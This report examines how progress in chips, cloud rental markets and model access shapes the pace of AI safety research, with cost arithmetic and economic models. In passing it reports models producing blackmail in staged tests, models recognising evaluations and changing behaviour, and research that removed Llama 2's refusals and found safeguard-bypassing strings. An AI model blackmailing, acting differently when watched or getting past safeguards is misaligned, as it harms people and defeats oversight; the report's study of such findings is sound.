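# How progress in chips, cloud computing and other fields affects the pace of AI safety research

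## What it means for AI safety research to depend on other fields

AI safety research is work on methods for making AI systems behave as intended and for detecting or limiting harm when they do not. Safety researchers depend on others for most of what they use. Semiconductor firms design the processors, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. AI developers train the language models (systems trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text) that many safety experiments examine, and much of the mathematics comes from older fields. An advance in any of these areas may speed up safety research, redirect it, or have no effect. Funders and governments need to know which, so they can judge whether safety methods will be ready in time and whether spending money outside the field would bring them sooner.

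### What counts as AI safety research

Interpretability is the part of AI safety research that tries to explain what happens inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A technique called sparse coding rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features", each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can name. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of the field by Arb Research, lists 44 outputs on sparse coding.

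Evaluation measures what a model does under given conditions. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) put models into a staged scenario and counted how often their output contained blackmail. DeepSeek-R1, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download, produced blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario. Alignment training changes the model. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) trained o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, to include a written safety specification in that reasoning. Theoretical work may need no model. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) consists of definitions, proofs and small worked examples about systems that earn a high score in ways their designers did not want.

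Studies define AI safety research differently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It covers assessing risks, developing safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures and misuse. The narrower *Shallow review* covers technical work meant to prevent future systems from having large unintended effects, and excludes topics such as misuse, societal resilience and secure data centres. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic analysis of how fast AI should advance, names only alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. A significant portion of the papers surveyed in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) concern safe reinforcement learning, which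 means keeping a system from acting unsafely while it learns by trial and reward.

Where we draw the boundary of AI safety research can settle a question about its dependence on other fields before anyone collects data. For example, a chip might have a built-in mechanism that lets a company prove it has kept a safety commitment without revealing its secrets. The Singapore Consensus lists research on such mechanisms among its priorities, so under its boundary the chip would directly help safety research, but under the *Shallow review*'s boundary most of that benefit would fall outside the field.

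### Three routes from one field to another

A spillover is an unintended effect of progress in one field on the pace of another. For example, a chip designer who wants faster video games may end up helping interpretability research. If a safety laboratory paid the designer for a special part, the benefit to safety research would be intended and so wouldn't be a spillover. Economists have studied spillovers from research and development (R&D) for decades. *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D* (Foster-McGregor and Mohnen, 2023) credits Zvi Griliches's 1979 work with the usual division into knowledge spillovers and rent spillovers. A knowledge spillover occurs when a field adopts an idea or method from another, and a rent spillover occurs when a buyer gets an improved product without paying the full value of the improvement.

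Progress in other fields can affect safety research through three routes, which are worth distinguishing because different events open and close them. An input can become cheaper or better. An input can become available to more people. Or safety researchers can adopt an idea from another field, which is a knowledge spillover in the strict sense.

In an imagined interpretability project, three university researchers want to know whether a language model has an internal signal for "this is a test". The question matters because the Singapore Consensus reports that some of the strongest systems can recognise an evaluation and change their behaviour in response, which makes the evaluation hard to trust. The team plans to feed the model thousands of test questions and thousands of ordinary ones, record the activations, use sparse coding to find features that appear mainly on the tests, and suppress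 those features to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Other fields can affect AI safety research through the inputs it uses (the input route). If the price of a processor-hour halves, a team can buy twice the compute (processing power for training, running or studying models) with the same grant. It can then search for more features, or repeat an experiment on a second model to see whether the result holds.

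Lack of access can also stop a project. If a developer offers its model only through a chat window, the team cannot record the model's activations, and cheaper processors do not help with that. The project becomes possible, even if prices have not changed, when a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model and a cloud company will rent out a few machines without a long contract.

The team took the idea of sparse coding from researchers in vision and signal processing, who had worked it out before anyone applied it to language models. Without it, the team would have had to inspect single artificial neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things at once. More processors would have let them inspect more neurons, but they would have met the same difficulty each time. Sparse coding on a large model also takes a lot of compute, so the borrowed idea makes cheaper compute more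 valuable.

### Whether a technique is found, and how soon

An advance in another field can change whether researchers ever find a safety technique without changing how soon they would find it, or the reverse.

Suppose a team has 100 candidate methods for detecting when a model is lying and tests one a week. The team thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does. If the list contains a working method, finding it will take about 50 weeks on average. If faster processors let the team test two candidates a week, the average wait drops to about 25 weeks, but the chance that the list contains a working method is still 50%. Suppose instead that processors stay the same and a new result in statistics lets the team replace its weakest candidates with better ones, which raises that chance to 70%. The list is still the same length, so finding a working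 method, if there is one, still takes about 50 weeks on average.

The distinction is harder to see when there is a deadline, because both kinds of advance raise the chance of success by a given date. If the team's funding runs out after 50 weeks, the original plan has a 25% chance of success by then. Faster processors raise that to 50%, and the better list raises it to 35%. An expert who says an outside advance makes a technique "more likely by 2030" could therefore mean that it speeds up the search or that it improves the list. The difference matters because more compute helps with a slow search but doesn't improve a bad list.

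### Elasticity, gross effect and net effect

Elasticity is the percentage change in research output that follows a 1% change in an input. An elasticity of one means output grows in proportion to the input, and zero means the input has no effect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of AI development, uses an elasticity of one half, at which quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same value, at which halving the share of compute that goes to research slows the pace to about 71% of its former level. In both models, one half is an assumption chosen to work through a scenario, and it applies to capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more, whatever its effect on safety.

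Gan makes a different assumption about safety research. In his model, the rate of safety learning depends on the share of a company's compute that goes to safety, not on the total amount. If all compute doubled and the shares stayed the same, safety learning would not directly speed up. This may be a reasonable simplification for asking who should give up compute for safety, which is Gan's purpose. But because the model has an answer built into it, it can't be used to find out whether cheaper chips help safety research.

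The gross effect of an outside advance is how much it speeds up safety research considered alone. The net effect is how much it speeds up safety research relative to capability research. Suppose cheaper chips make safety research 20% faster and capability research 40% faster. The gross effect is positive, but the net effect is negative because safety research has lost about 14% of its pace relative to capability research. This case is realistic because the two kinds of research often run on the same machines. Gan quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development, customers and internal use. His reference scenario gives capability research 50% of the compute, customers 45% and safety research 5%. He also notes that outsiders would find it hard to tell safety work from capability work,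 and that legitimate safety work can advance capability. The net effect might therefore be hard to compute even with careful accounting.

### Why the evidence is indirect

To say that AI safety research depends on another field is to claim that it would have gone differently without that field's progress. For example, if interpretability depended on cheap processors, it would have moved more slowly or in a different direction had processors been expensive. Nobody can rerun the past decade with chip prices frozen, so researchers use proxies they can measure. Patents are classified by technical field and cite earlier inventions, so researchers can count how often one field's inventions build on another's. Citations between papers allow the same count for scholarship, and show which outside work safety researchers chose to acknowledge. Researchers can also ask experts how much sooner, or how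 much more likely, a safety advance would be if some outside advance came first.

There is very little direct evidence on how much safety research depends on other fields. The closest thing to a measurement is *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. It collected 521 papers and blog posts from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the *Shallow review* and used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how much each one's central result depended on strong AI models. The model could score 477 of them.

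| Score | What it means | Share of the 477 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Older, smaller or specialised models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also supported the central result | 32.9% |
| 4 | Only the strongest models of the day could establish the result | 2.7% |

The reward-hacking paper scored 1, *Agentic Misalignment* scored 3 and *Deliberative Alignment* scored 4. Scores varied widely between subfields. All 43 theoretical papers and 86.5% of the 104 interpretability papers scored 1 or 2, while 62.5% of the work on evaluations scored 3.

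The author labelled only ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five. All five disagreements were between scores 2 and 3, so the sizes of those two groups are uncertain. The rarity of score 4 seems more reliable, since the model gave that score to only 5% of a 100-paper sample even when instructed to favour high scores. But the collection contains no unpublished work from inside the leading AI companies, where one would most expect to find research that needs the strongest models.

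The scores are also hard to interpret because they compare each paper with the best models of its own time. A 2024 paper that used Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, scored 2, although nobody could have run that experiment in 2019. A score of 2 is thus compatible with heavy dependence on capability progress from a year or two earlier. The dates fit this reading. Scores of 1 and 2 made up 88% of the work from 2019 to 2022 and 61% in 2023, when capable chat models had arrived, and the share has barely changed since. The analysis also measures only dependence on model strength, not on chip prices or cloud access, and a theoretical paper with a score of 1 may depend entirely on mathematics from another field.

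*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* is almost the only work on that last kind of dependence. It uses a rough model to estimate what academics in adjacent areas add to AI safety, and puts their contribution at least on the same order as that of the effective altruism movement, an early funder of the field. It states high confidence that the contribution is notable but low confidence in the particular numbers.

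Most other evidence concerns AI or technology as a whole, but some of it also applies to safety research. Griliches (1992), in *The Search for R&D Spillovers*, found many of the individual studies flawed but was left with the impression that spillovers are "both prevalent and important". It is therefore reasonable to presume that safety research receives some spillovers, though this evidence does not show how large they are. Price data apply almost unchanged, because safety and capability researchers rent the same processors.

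Measures of how one field responds to others are hard to apply to AI safety research. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) uses citations to trace close two-way flows between control engineering and machine learning, but any safety papers it includes are counted within much larger groups. With patents, it is uncertain even which ones count as AI. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods of identifying AI patents among US patents from 1990 to 2019. Of the patents that at least one method labelled as AI, all four agreed on 1.36%.

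A figure for AI as a whole also combines safety research with a much larger body of capability research. Using it for safety research means assuming that both respond equally to the outside advance, and therefore that the net effect is zero.

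## How cheaper computing changes which safety experiments are possible

Lower chip prices apply to safety researchers as much as to anyone else in AI, but the effect on their research is harder to judge. It depends on how much of a project is computation and whether extra computation can make up for a shortage of people.

### From the chip factory to the experiment

New generations of AI chips tend to cost more than old ones but do many more operations per second. As long as performance rises faster than price, a dollar buys more operations, and a team with a fixed grant can run more experiments or bigger ones.

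Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. For each quarter, Epoch divided the total peak speed of all the chips sold, across 24 chip models, by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars. With only 12 quarters of data, the 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over the market. For most of a two-year safety project that began in early 2023, performance per dollar would have barely improved.

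A safety team may not get the full 49% either. Epoch uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, but slow memory, slow connections between chips or poor software often keep real experiments well below those speeds. Epoch also uses the purchase price of chips, whereas most outside researchers rent them.

In 2026 chip factories became the main limit on computing supply. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a policy report from a Washington think tank, TSMC used about 70% of its capacity for 3-nanometre chips in early 2025. Since late 2025 it has run near or above 100%, partly by delaying maintenance. Customers have booked its next generation of capacity through 2028, and a new factory takes two to four years to build. Memory is also scarce. AI chips use stacked memory, which takes three to four times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary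 memory, and some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

Much of this shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC and the big memory makers invested less than they had in 2022. Changes in chip manufacturing can therefore take several years to affect safety research. The shortage also makes Epoch's trend a doubtful guide to 2026, because the data stop just when the shortage became severe. CNAS found that by May 2026, Nvidia's H100 chip from 2023 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

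Even the full 49% a year is much slower than the growth in compute used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020. If both trends held for three years, a fixed budget would buy 3.3 times as much compute, but a frontier training run would need 125 times as much. The share of a frontier run that the budget could cover would fall by more than 97%. Cheaper chips therefore make it easier to repeat last year's experiments, but experiments that involve training a model of the newest size become harder to afford.

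### What a team gets from cheaper compute

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function. A simple one for research is the Cobb-Douglas function:

output = A × researchers^a × compute^b

Here *a* and *b* are the elasticities of output with respect to researchers and compute, and *A* is everything else that affects a team's productivity. In this function the two inputs can substitute for each other, so a team that loses a researcher can restore its output by buying more compute, although each further loss takes more compute to offset than the last.

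If a team keeps the same staff and spends a fixed sum on compute, halving the price of compute doubles the amount it can buy and multiplies its output by 2^b, where b is the elasticity of output with respect to compute. Output rises by about 7% if b is 0.1, 23% if it is 0.3, and 52% if it is 0.6. By the same formula, Epoch's 49% annual growth in compute per dollar would raise research output by about 4%, 13% or 27% a year.

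A team's budget hints at which elasticity applies to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), an economic analysis of AI systems speeding up AI research, shows that if a company chooses its inputs to minimise cost, and doubling every input doubles its research effort, the elasticity of that effort with respect to an input equals the input's share of spending. This is because the company shifts money between inputs until the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on salaries. If it spends twice as much on compute as on salaries, 1% more compute costs twice as much as 1% more staff, so it must also add twice as much effort.

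If the three university researchers looking for a "this is a test" signal spent $450,000 on salaries and $50,000 on compute, compute would be 10% of their spending. Their elasticity would be about 0.1, and halving the price of compute would get them about 7% more research. But the spending share is weak evidence of elasticity for safety teams. A university group may use donated computing credits that never appear in its budget, and a company's safety team may get a fixed allocation of processors and be unable to buy more at any price. The share also reflects only what the buyer believes about the value of compute, which may be wrong.

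Cobb-Douglas can also be the wrong function. Suppose every experiment needs one researcher for a month and 1,000 processor-hours, and neither can replace the other. Three researchers can then run three experiments a month, using 3,000 hours. If the team can already afford those hours, halving the price of compute adds no experiments. It would save 5% of the budget in the example above, and the team would get about 5% more research if it could turn that saving into extra researcher time, but none if there were nobody suitable to hire. If the same three researchers could afford only 1,000 hours at the original price, halving it would double their output. The elasticity is zero in the first case and one in the second, although the experiments are identical.

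### How far researchers and compute replace each other

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ equals one. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements, meaning that each needs the other, when it is below one. At zero they must be used in fixed proportions, like the researcher-month and the 1,000 processor-hours.

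Researchers save compute by thinking harder about what to run. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, a set of interviews with AI researchers, gives examples such as catching subtle bugs, stopping unpromising runs early, and testing an idea on a small model before a large one. But the interviewees expected how long experiments take to limit progress, even with abundant labour.

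Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 company-years of data on headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and compute use between 2014 and 2024. They then checked whether the companies used more compute per employee when wages rose relative to the price of compute. The companies did, and the effect was strong. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

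Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Because useful experiments may have to grow as models do, they measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and implies that the inputs are almost perfect complements. Both estimates use the same data but different prices. Over the decade, an operation became much cheaper, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

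Both estimates have further problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate dropped from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. That would make research compute nine times training compute, though the two figures may count different things. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

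Forecasters mostly pick values in between. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses Cobb-Douglas. Its ranges, which METR describes as "basically educated guesses", imply a compute elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.9. The note builds on the more detailed AI Futures Model, which treats the inputs as slight complements, with a median estimate equivalent to a σ of 0.87. That model's developers objected to Cobb-Douglas because it implies that unlimited compute would produce unlimited progress with no extra researchers. METR replies that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little over the forecast period for this to matter much.

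Whether σ matters depends on the size of the change in compute. The table shows how much extra output a team would get from more compute if its compute elasticity starts at 0.3 and its staff stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, counting operations) | +27% | +192% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | +23% | +100% |
| 0.87 (AI Futures Model) | +22% | +84% |
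| 0 (fixed proportions, neither input in excess at the start) | 0% | 0% |

For a single halving of the price, the first three rows are nearly the same, so a funder would do better to find out the elasticity than to argue about σ. At Epoch's rate, a tenfold gain takes just under six years, and by then the rows differ widely.

All of these estimates concern research at AI companies as a whole, which is mostly capability research, so they are not estimates for safety research specifically. Still, counting operations may suit published safety work better than counting near-frontier experiments, because few of the papers and posts in the LessWrong analysis needed the strongest models of the time. Unpublished work inside the companies might be quite different.

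Better evidence would have to come from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They admit that this would be expensive and suggest using AI labour as a cheaper substitute for human labour. Ho and Whitfill also argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data are less reliable than most people realise. A safety team could run a similar trial by giving randomly chosen projects double their usual compute and seeing whether they finish sooner or find more.

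### Interpretability, evaluations and theory

An average for safety research would hide large differences between kinds of work. Some rough arithmetic shows where the compute goes.

Interpretability researchers might study a large open model with 70 billion weights, arranged in 80 layers that each produce 8,192 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word). Running text through such a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so a billion tokens take 140 billion billion operations, or about 100 hours on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Using sparse coding to learn a dictionary of a million features for one layer takes about 70 more hours. Studying one layer therefore takes around 170 processor-hours, which a small grant can cover. Studying all 80 layers takes about 5,600, because the team can run the text through the model once but must learn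 a separate dictionary for every layer.

An interpretability team with little compute has to guess which layer matters, and it misses the result if it guesses wrong. If cheaper compute gives the team thirty times as much, it can search every layer. But someone still has to work out what the features mean and check that suppressing them has the expected effect. If people do this by hand, they won't keep up with a million features per layer, and more compute will only add to the backlog.

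Cheaper computing makes it easier to detect rare dangerous actions by AI agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The compute cost of an agent evaluation is roughly the number of tasks, times the number of attempts at each, times the number of models, times the cost of a run. Suppose a run costs $5 and a team is looking for a dangerous action that the agent takes once in every 1,000 runs on average. With $7,500, the team can afford 1,500 runs, which gives it a 78% chance of seeing the action at least once. If the cost of a run halves, the team can afford 3,000 runs, and the chance rises to 95%. To have the same chance of seeing an action that occurs once in 10,000 runs, it would need ten times as many runs.

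More runs help less when the behaviour is common and the team wants to measure its rate. With 100 trials, a figure like DeepSeek-R1's 79% blackmail rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and doubling the trials only reduces it to about 3. Precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, so its elasticity with respect to compute is at most one half. If an agent needs eight hours to finish a task, renting more processors lets the team run more agents at once but does not make any of them finish sooner.

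The price of a run also falls for reasons other than better chips. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given level of performance on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, has fallen by around five to ten times a year for frontier models. That is much faster than the 49% a year from hardware, so most of the fall must have come from elsewhere, such as more efficient models or lower profit margins. An evaluation that needs only a given level of ability therefore gets cheaper quickly. But safety evaluators often need to test the newest model, and that may not get cheaper, since the paper also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using costlier models.

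Theory has needed the least compute. Halving the price of processors would have barely helped with the proofs in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. This could change if AI systems take over part of the work. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, once an AI system can replace a researcher, the supply of research labour equals the number of people plus the number of copies of the system that the available compute can run, so buying more compute also buys more research labour. Cheaper chips would then help even a theorist who today needs only a whiteboard, as soon as a model could search for proofs or counterexamples reliably enough to be worth its running cost. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of this is already happening, since Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute AI companies spend on running models for research.

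### The hardware lottery

So far, cheaper compute has only changed how much of an existing kind of research a team can do, but it might also affect which kinds of research exist. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, use neural networks as the example. Researchers long neglected them because the hardware of the time could not run them well. Graphics chips, designed for drawing images, turned out to be good at doing many similar calculations at once, which is what neural networks need. Hooker expects the effect to get stronger as chips become more specialised, because pursuing an idea that doesn't fit them will cost more.

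If the same thing happens in safety research, methods that run well on AI chips should become popular even where other methods are equally promising. Sparse coding looks like an example. Applying it to a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which AI chips do very well. But it could just as well have become popular because it gave researchers features they could name.

Methods that lost out are not clear evidence for the hardware lottery either. For example, one could try to prove that a network never produces a certain output by checking every combination of its artificial neurons being on or off. AI chips are badly suited to this branching search, but an exhaustive check of a large model would be infeasible on any hardware. Each additional neuron doubles the number of combinations, so a chip that ran the search twice as fast could handle only one more neuron in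 the same time.

The hardware lottery probably affects safety research more through the systems that researchers study. Neural networks became dominant partly because of graphics chips, and today's interpretability research exists largely because it is hard to see from a network's weights why it produces a given output. If hardware had favoured systems built from explicit rules, safety researchers would have spent less effort on finding out what happens inside a model and more on other problems.

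A fairer test needs a hardware change that helps one method and hurts another for reasons unrelated to their merits, and the memory shortage comes close. The interpretability team above could save its activations and reuse them for every later experiment. At two bytes per number, the activations for a billion tokens take up about 16 terabytes for one layer and 1.3 petabytes for all 80. CNAS reports that the price of flash storage rose by more than 300% in 2025, while the average chip buyer got 91% more performance per dollar than the year before. If hardware affects which safety methods researchers use, teams should have started to recompute activations instead of storing them, and methods that need a lot of storage should have become less common relative to methods that mostly need arithmetic.

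## How cloud services and model access decide who can do the work

Most safety researchers outside the AI companies rent processors by the hour from a cloud company, which buys and maintains the machines. Cheaper chips therefore help these researchers only if a cloud company will rent to them on terms they can meet. They also need a model to study, and the model's developer decides how much of it they can see or change.

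### Paying by the hour

Searching all 80 layers of a large open model takes about 5,600 processor-hours, or 29 days on a server with eight H100 processors. If such a server costs $300,000, a university team with a $50,000 compute budget would have to spend six times that budget to buy a machine it needs for a month. Renting the processors at $2.35 per hour each would cost about $13,000. The team would have to run the server continuously for 22 months before buying became cheaper than renting, even if electricity and maintenance were free.

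Renting also lets a team work faster and stop earlier. The search costs the same on 80 processors for three days as on eight for a month, so the team can have its results in the first week. If the first ten layers show that the idea is wrong, the team can stop after about 800 processor-hours (100 to run the text through the model and 70 for each layer) and will have spent less than $2,000. This matters a lot in exploratory research, where most ideas fail.

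### How scarcity changes the terms

All of this assumes that the cloud company has idle machines and will rent them out for a few days. In 2026 that was often untrue, because demand for AI services rose while chip factories were already running at full capacity.

GPU rents rose, although estimates of the increase differ. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the rent of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of 38%. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers and buyers of computing every month, but it also arranges rentals itself, so it is not a neutral observer. Sources in China described a rise of 20% to 30%, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*. By October 2026, SemiAnalysis' figure for the rise over the past year had reached 60%, according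 to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*.

News outlets have also reported figures from Ornn Data, obtained through the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, but their accounts differ. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives a 35% rise in H100 rents since January, while a Russian report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 54%. The Russian report also shows rents falling to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis reported them climbing. Ornn and SemiAnalysis may be tracking different parts of the market, since SemiAnalysis' figure covers only one-year contracts. All the sources report higher rents in the autumn than a year or so earlier, but a safety funder can't rely on much more than that.

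For a small team, the new contract terms matter more than the higher price. Cloud companies used to rent out clusters without a long commitment. The Hindustan Times article reports that they now often require contracts of several years, with up to 30% paid upfront and sometimes a guarantor. Even a one-year contract for a single eight-processor server at $2.35 an hour would cost the university team about $165,000. A 30% deposit would be $49,000, almost its whole compute budget, and the team would need only 8% of the hours it had paid for. The hourly price rose by 38%, but the team's minimum spend rose from about $13,000 to $165,000.

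Posted prices can hide a shortage of chips. SemiAnalysis explains that providers rarely change their prices for on-demand rental, which has no fixed term, so they run out of machines well before prices rise. In early 2026 the firm found no on-demand capacity for any type of AI chip. When it looked for 64 H100s or the slightly newer H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. AI companies made the shortage worse by renewing their contracts on older chips, which would otherwise have gone back on the market. Small customers can't outbid these companies. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

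Small customers also tend to pay more per hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. A team with no bargaining power probably pays closer to the advertised rate. In late November SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic and Google, reportedly cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. According to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, this brought small customers closer to the bulk rates large customers already paid. The cut may be an early sign that the shortage is easing, but it is only one company's price.

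### Four levels of access to a model

The lowest level of access is text queries. Researchers send a prompt to the developer's servers and get the model's answer back. They need no processors of their own, and they can measure anything that shows up in the answers, such as how often a model produces blackmail in a staged scenario. Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues built a lie detector that needs only text. After a suspected lie, it sends the model a fixed set of unrelated questions and classifies the statement as a lie or not based on the answers. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, supported the work with computing time.

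Researchers who can only send a model text queries can't see what inside it produced an answer. If the model refuses to explain how to break into a network, they can't tell from the refusal alone whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard blocked it. The developer can also withdraw the model halfway through a study, and then nobody can repeat the experiments.

Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The customer uploads the examples, and the developer trains the model and keeps it on its own servers. Researchers can then test how training changes the model's behaviour. Berglund, Tong and colleagues, for example, found that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. A study like this requires control over the training examples but not over the weights. A safety team could also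 give a model a hidden flaw and check whether an evaluation detects it. But the developer chooses the training method and can reject examples it considers harmful, which can rule out experiments on how safeguards fail. The team also still sees only text, so it can't compare the model's activations before and after training.

Researchers who can download a model's weights can, without asking permission, record activations, suppress features, train the model however they like and keep a copy so that others can check the result. Gade, Lermen and colleagues showed that they could train Llama 2, whose weights Meta had published, to refuse fewer than 1% of harmful instructions for a few hundred dollars. A developer that controlled access and screened training examples could have blocked that experiment. Work on open weights can also reveal weaknesses in closed models. Zou, Wang and colleagues used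 open models to find strings of text that bypass safeguards, and some of the same strings worked on GPT-4.

Open weights do not let researchers look inside the strongest closed models. Many developers also publish the weights without the training data, so it may be impossible to trace where a behaviour came from. How much the lack of access to closed models matters depends partly on how far open models lag behind them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. These figures do not cover other skills, and a closed model's safety training may produce behaviour that no open model shares.

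Open weights are free to download, but running them requires paying for processors. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion weights needs at least 13, even at one byte per weight. The rental shortage therefore affects research on open weights much more than research by text query. In December 2026 Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that processor rents had risen 20% to 70% in a year while the price of model output per token had fallen. If safety teams faced similar prices, evaluations by text query became cheaper while interpretability on rented machines became more expensive. Some teams may have switched from interpretability to evaluations for that reason alone.

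The highest level of access is to a developer's internal systems. Staff can examine versions of a model saved during training, search the training data, change the training and test a model before release. *Deliberative Alignment* required this access because it changed how OpenAI trained o1.

Outsiders sometimes get part of this access. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, a median run cost $168, so all 12 would have cost roughly $2,000. A university group could afford that, but it could not have run the same test with ordinary access, because AISI used versions without the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks. Permission was a bigger obstacle here than the price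 of compute. A developer that grants special access can also set conditions on it or end it, and other researchers can't easily check the results.

### Free computing and its rules

Some startups have dealt with the shortage by pooling their demand. The Hindustan Times article describes a startup that needed 120 processors for two months and couldn't find a suitable contract. Its backer, Y Combinator, set up a shared cluster for the companies it funds. Charities and governments have provided something similar to safety researchers for longer.

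The Center for AI Safety lends out a computing cluster. In 2025, it listed the cluster as having 256 A100s, a chip that Nvidia released in 2020. If all 256 run all year, they supply about 2.2 million processor-hours. The center's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* says the cluster runs on Oracle's commercial cloud, so changes in the rental market can also affect the center.

The Center for AI Safety's *New Project Approval Form* lists the rules. Staff must approve each project in advance, and access lasts for one or two four-month periods, after which the team can apply for more. There is no cap on a project's processor-hours, but a single job can run for at most 48 hours without special permission, and the scheduling software gives low priority to jobs that need many processors at once. A search through 80 layers fits these rules more easily than a long training run because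 the team can split it into many short jobs. Teams may be unable to reserve any machines before big conference deadlines, when demand is high. In 2025 the center accepted new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

The center also excludes work that improves general capabilities, even if that would also improve safety. This rule is meant to speed up safety research without speeding up capability research. Under the center's rules, all of the cluster's outside projects are safety work, but the center defines safety work broadly and has supported projects such as a method for detecting Android malware.

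The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is far larger and has a broader purpose. It is free for academics, public researchers and smaller companies. The official guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes it as a way to speed up AI innovation and support economic growth. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Gateway route, one of several ways to get access, gives a UK-based team up to 10,000 processor-hours over three months but no money, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. That is well over what the 80-layer search needs, but the university team would still have to fund its salaries, which cost nine times as much as its compute.

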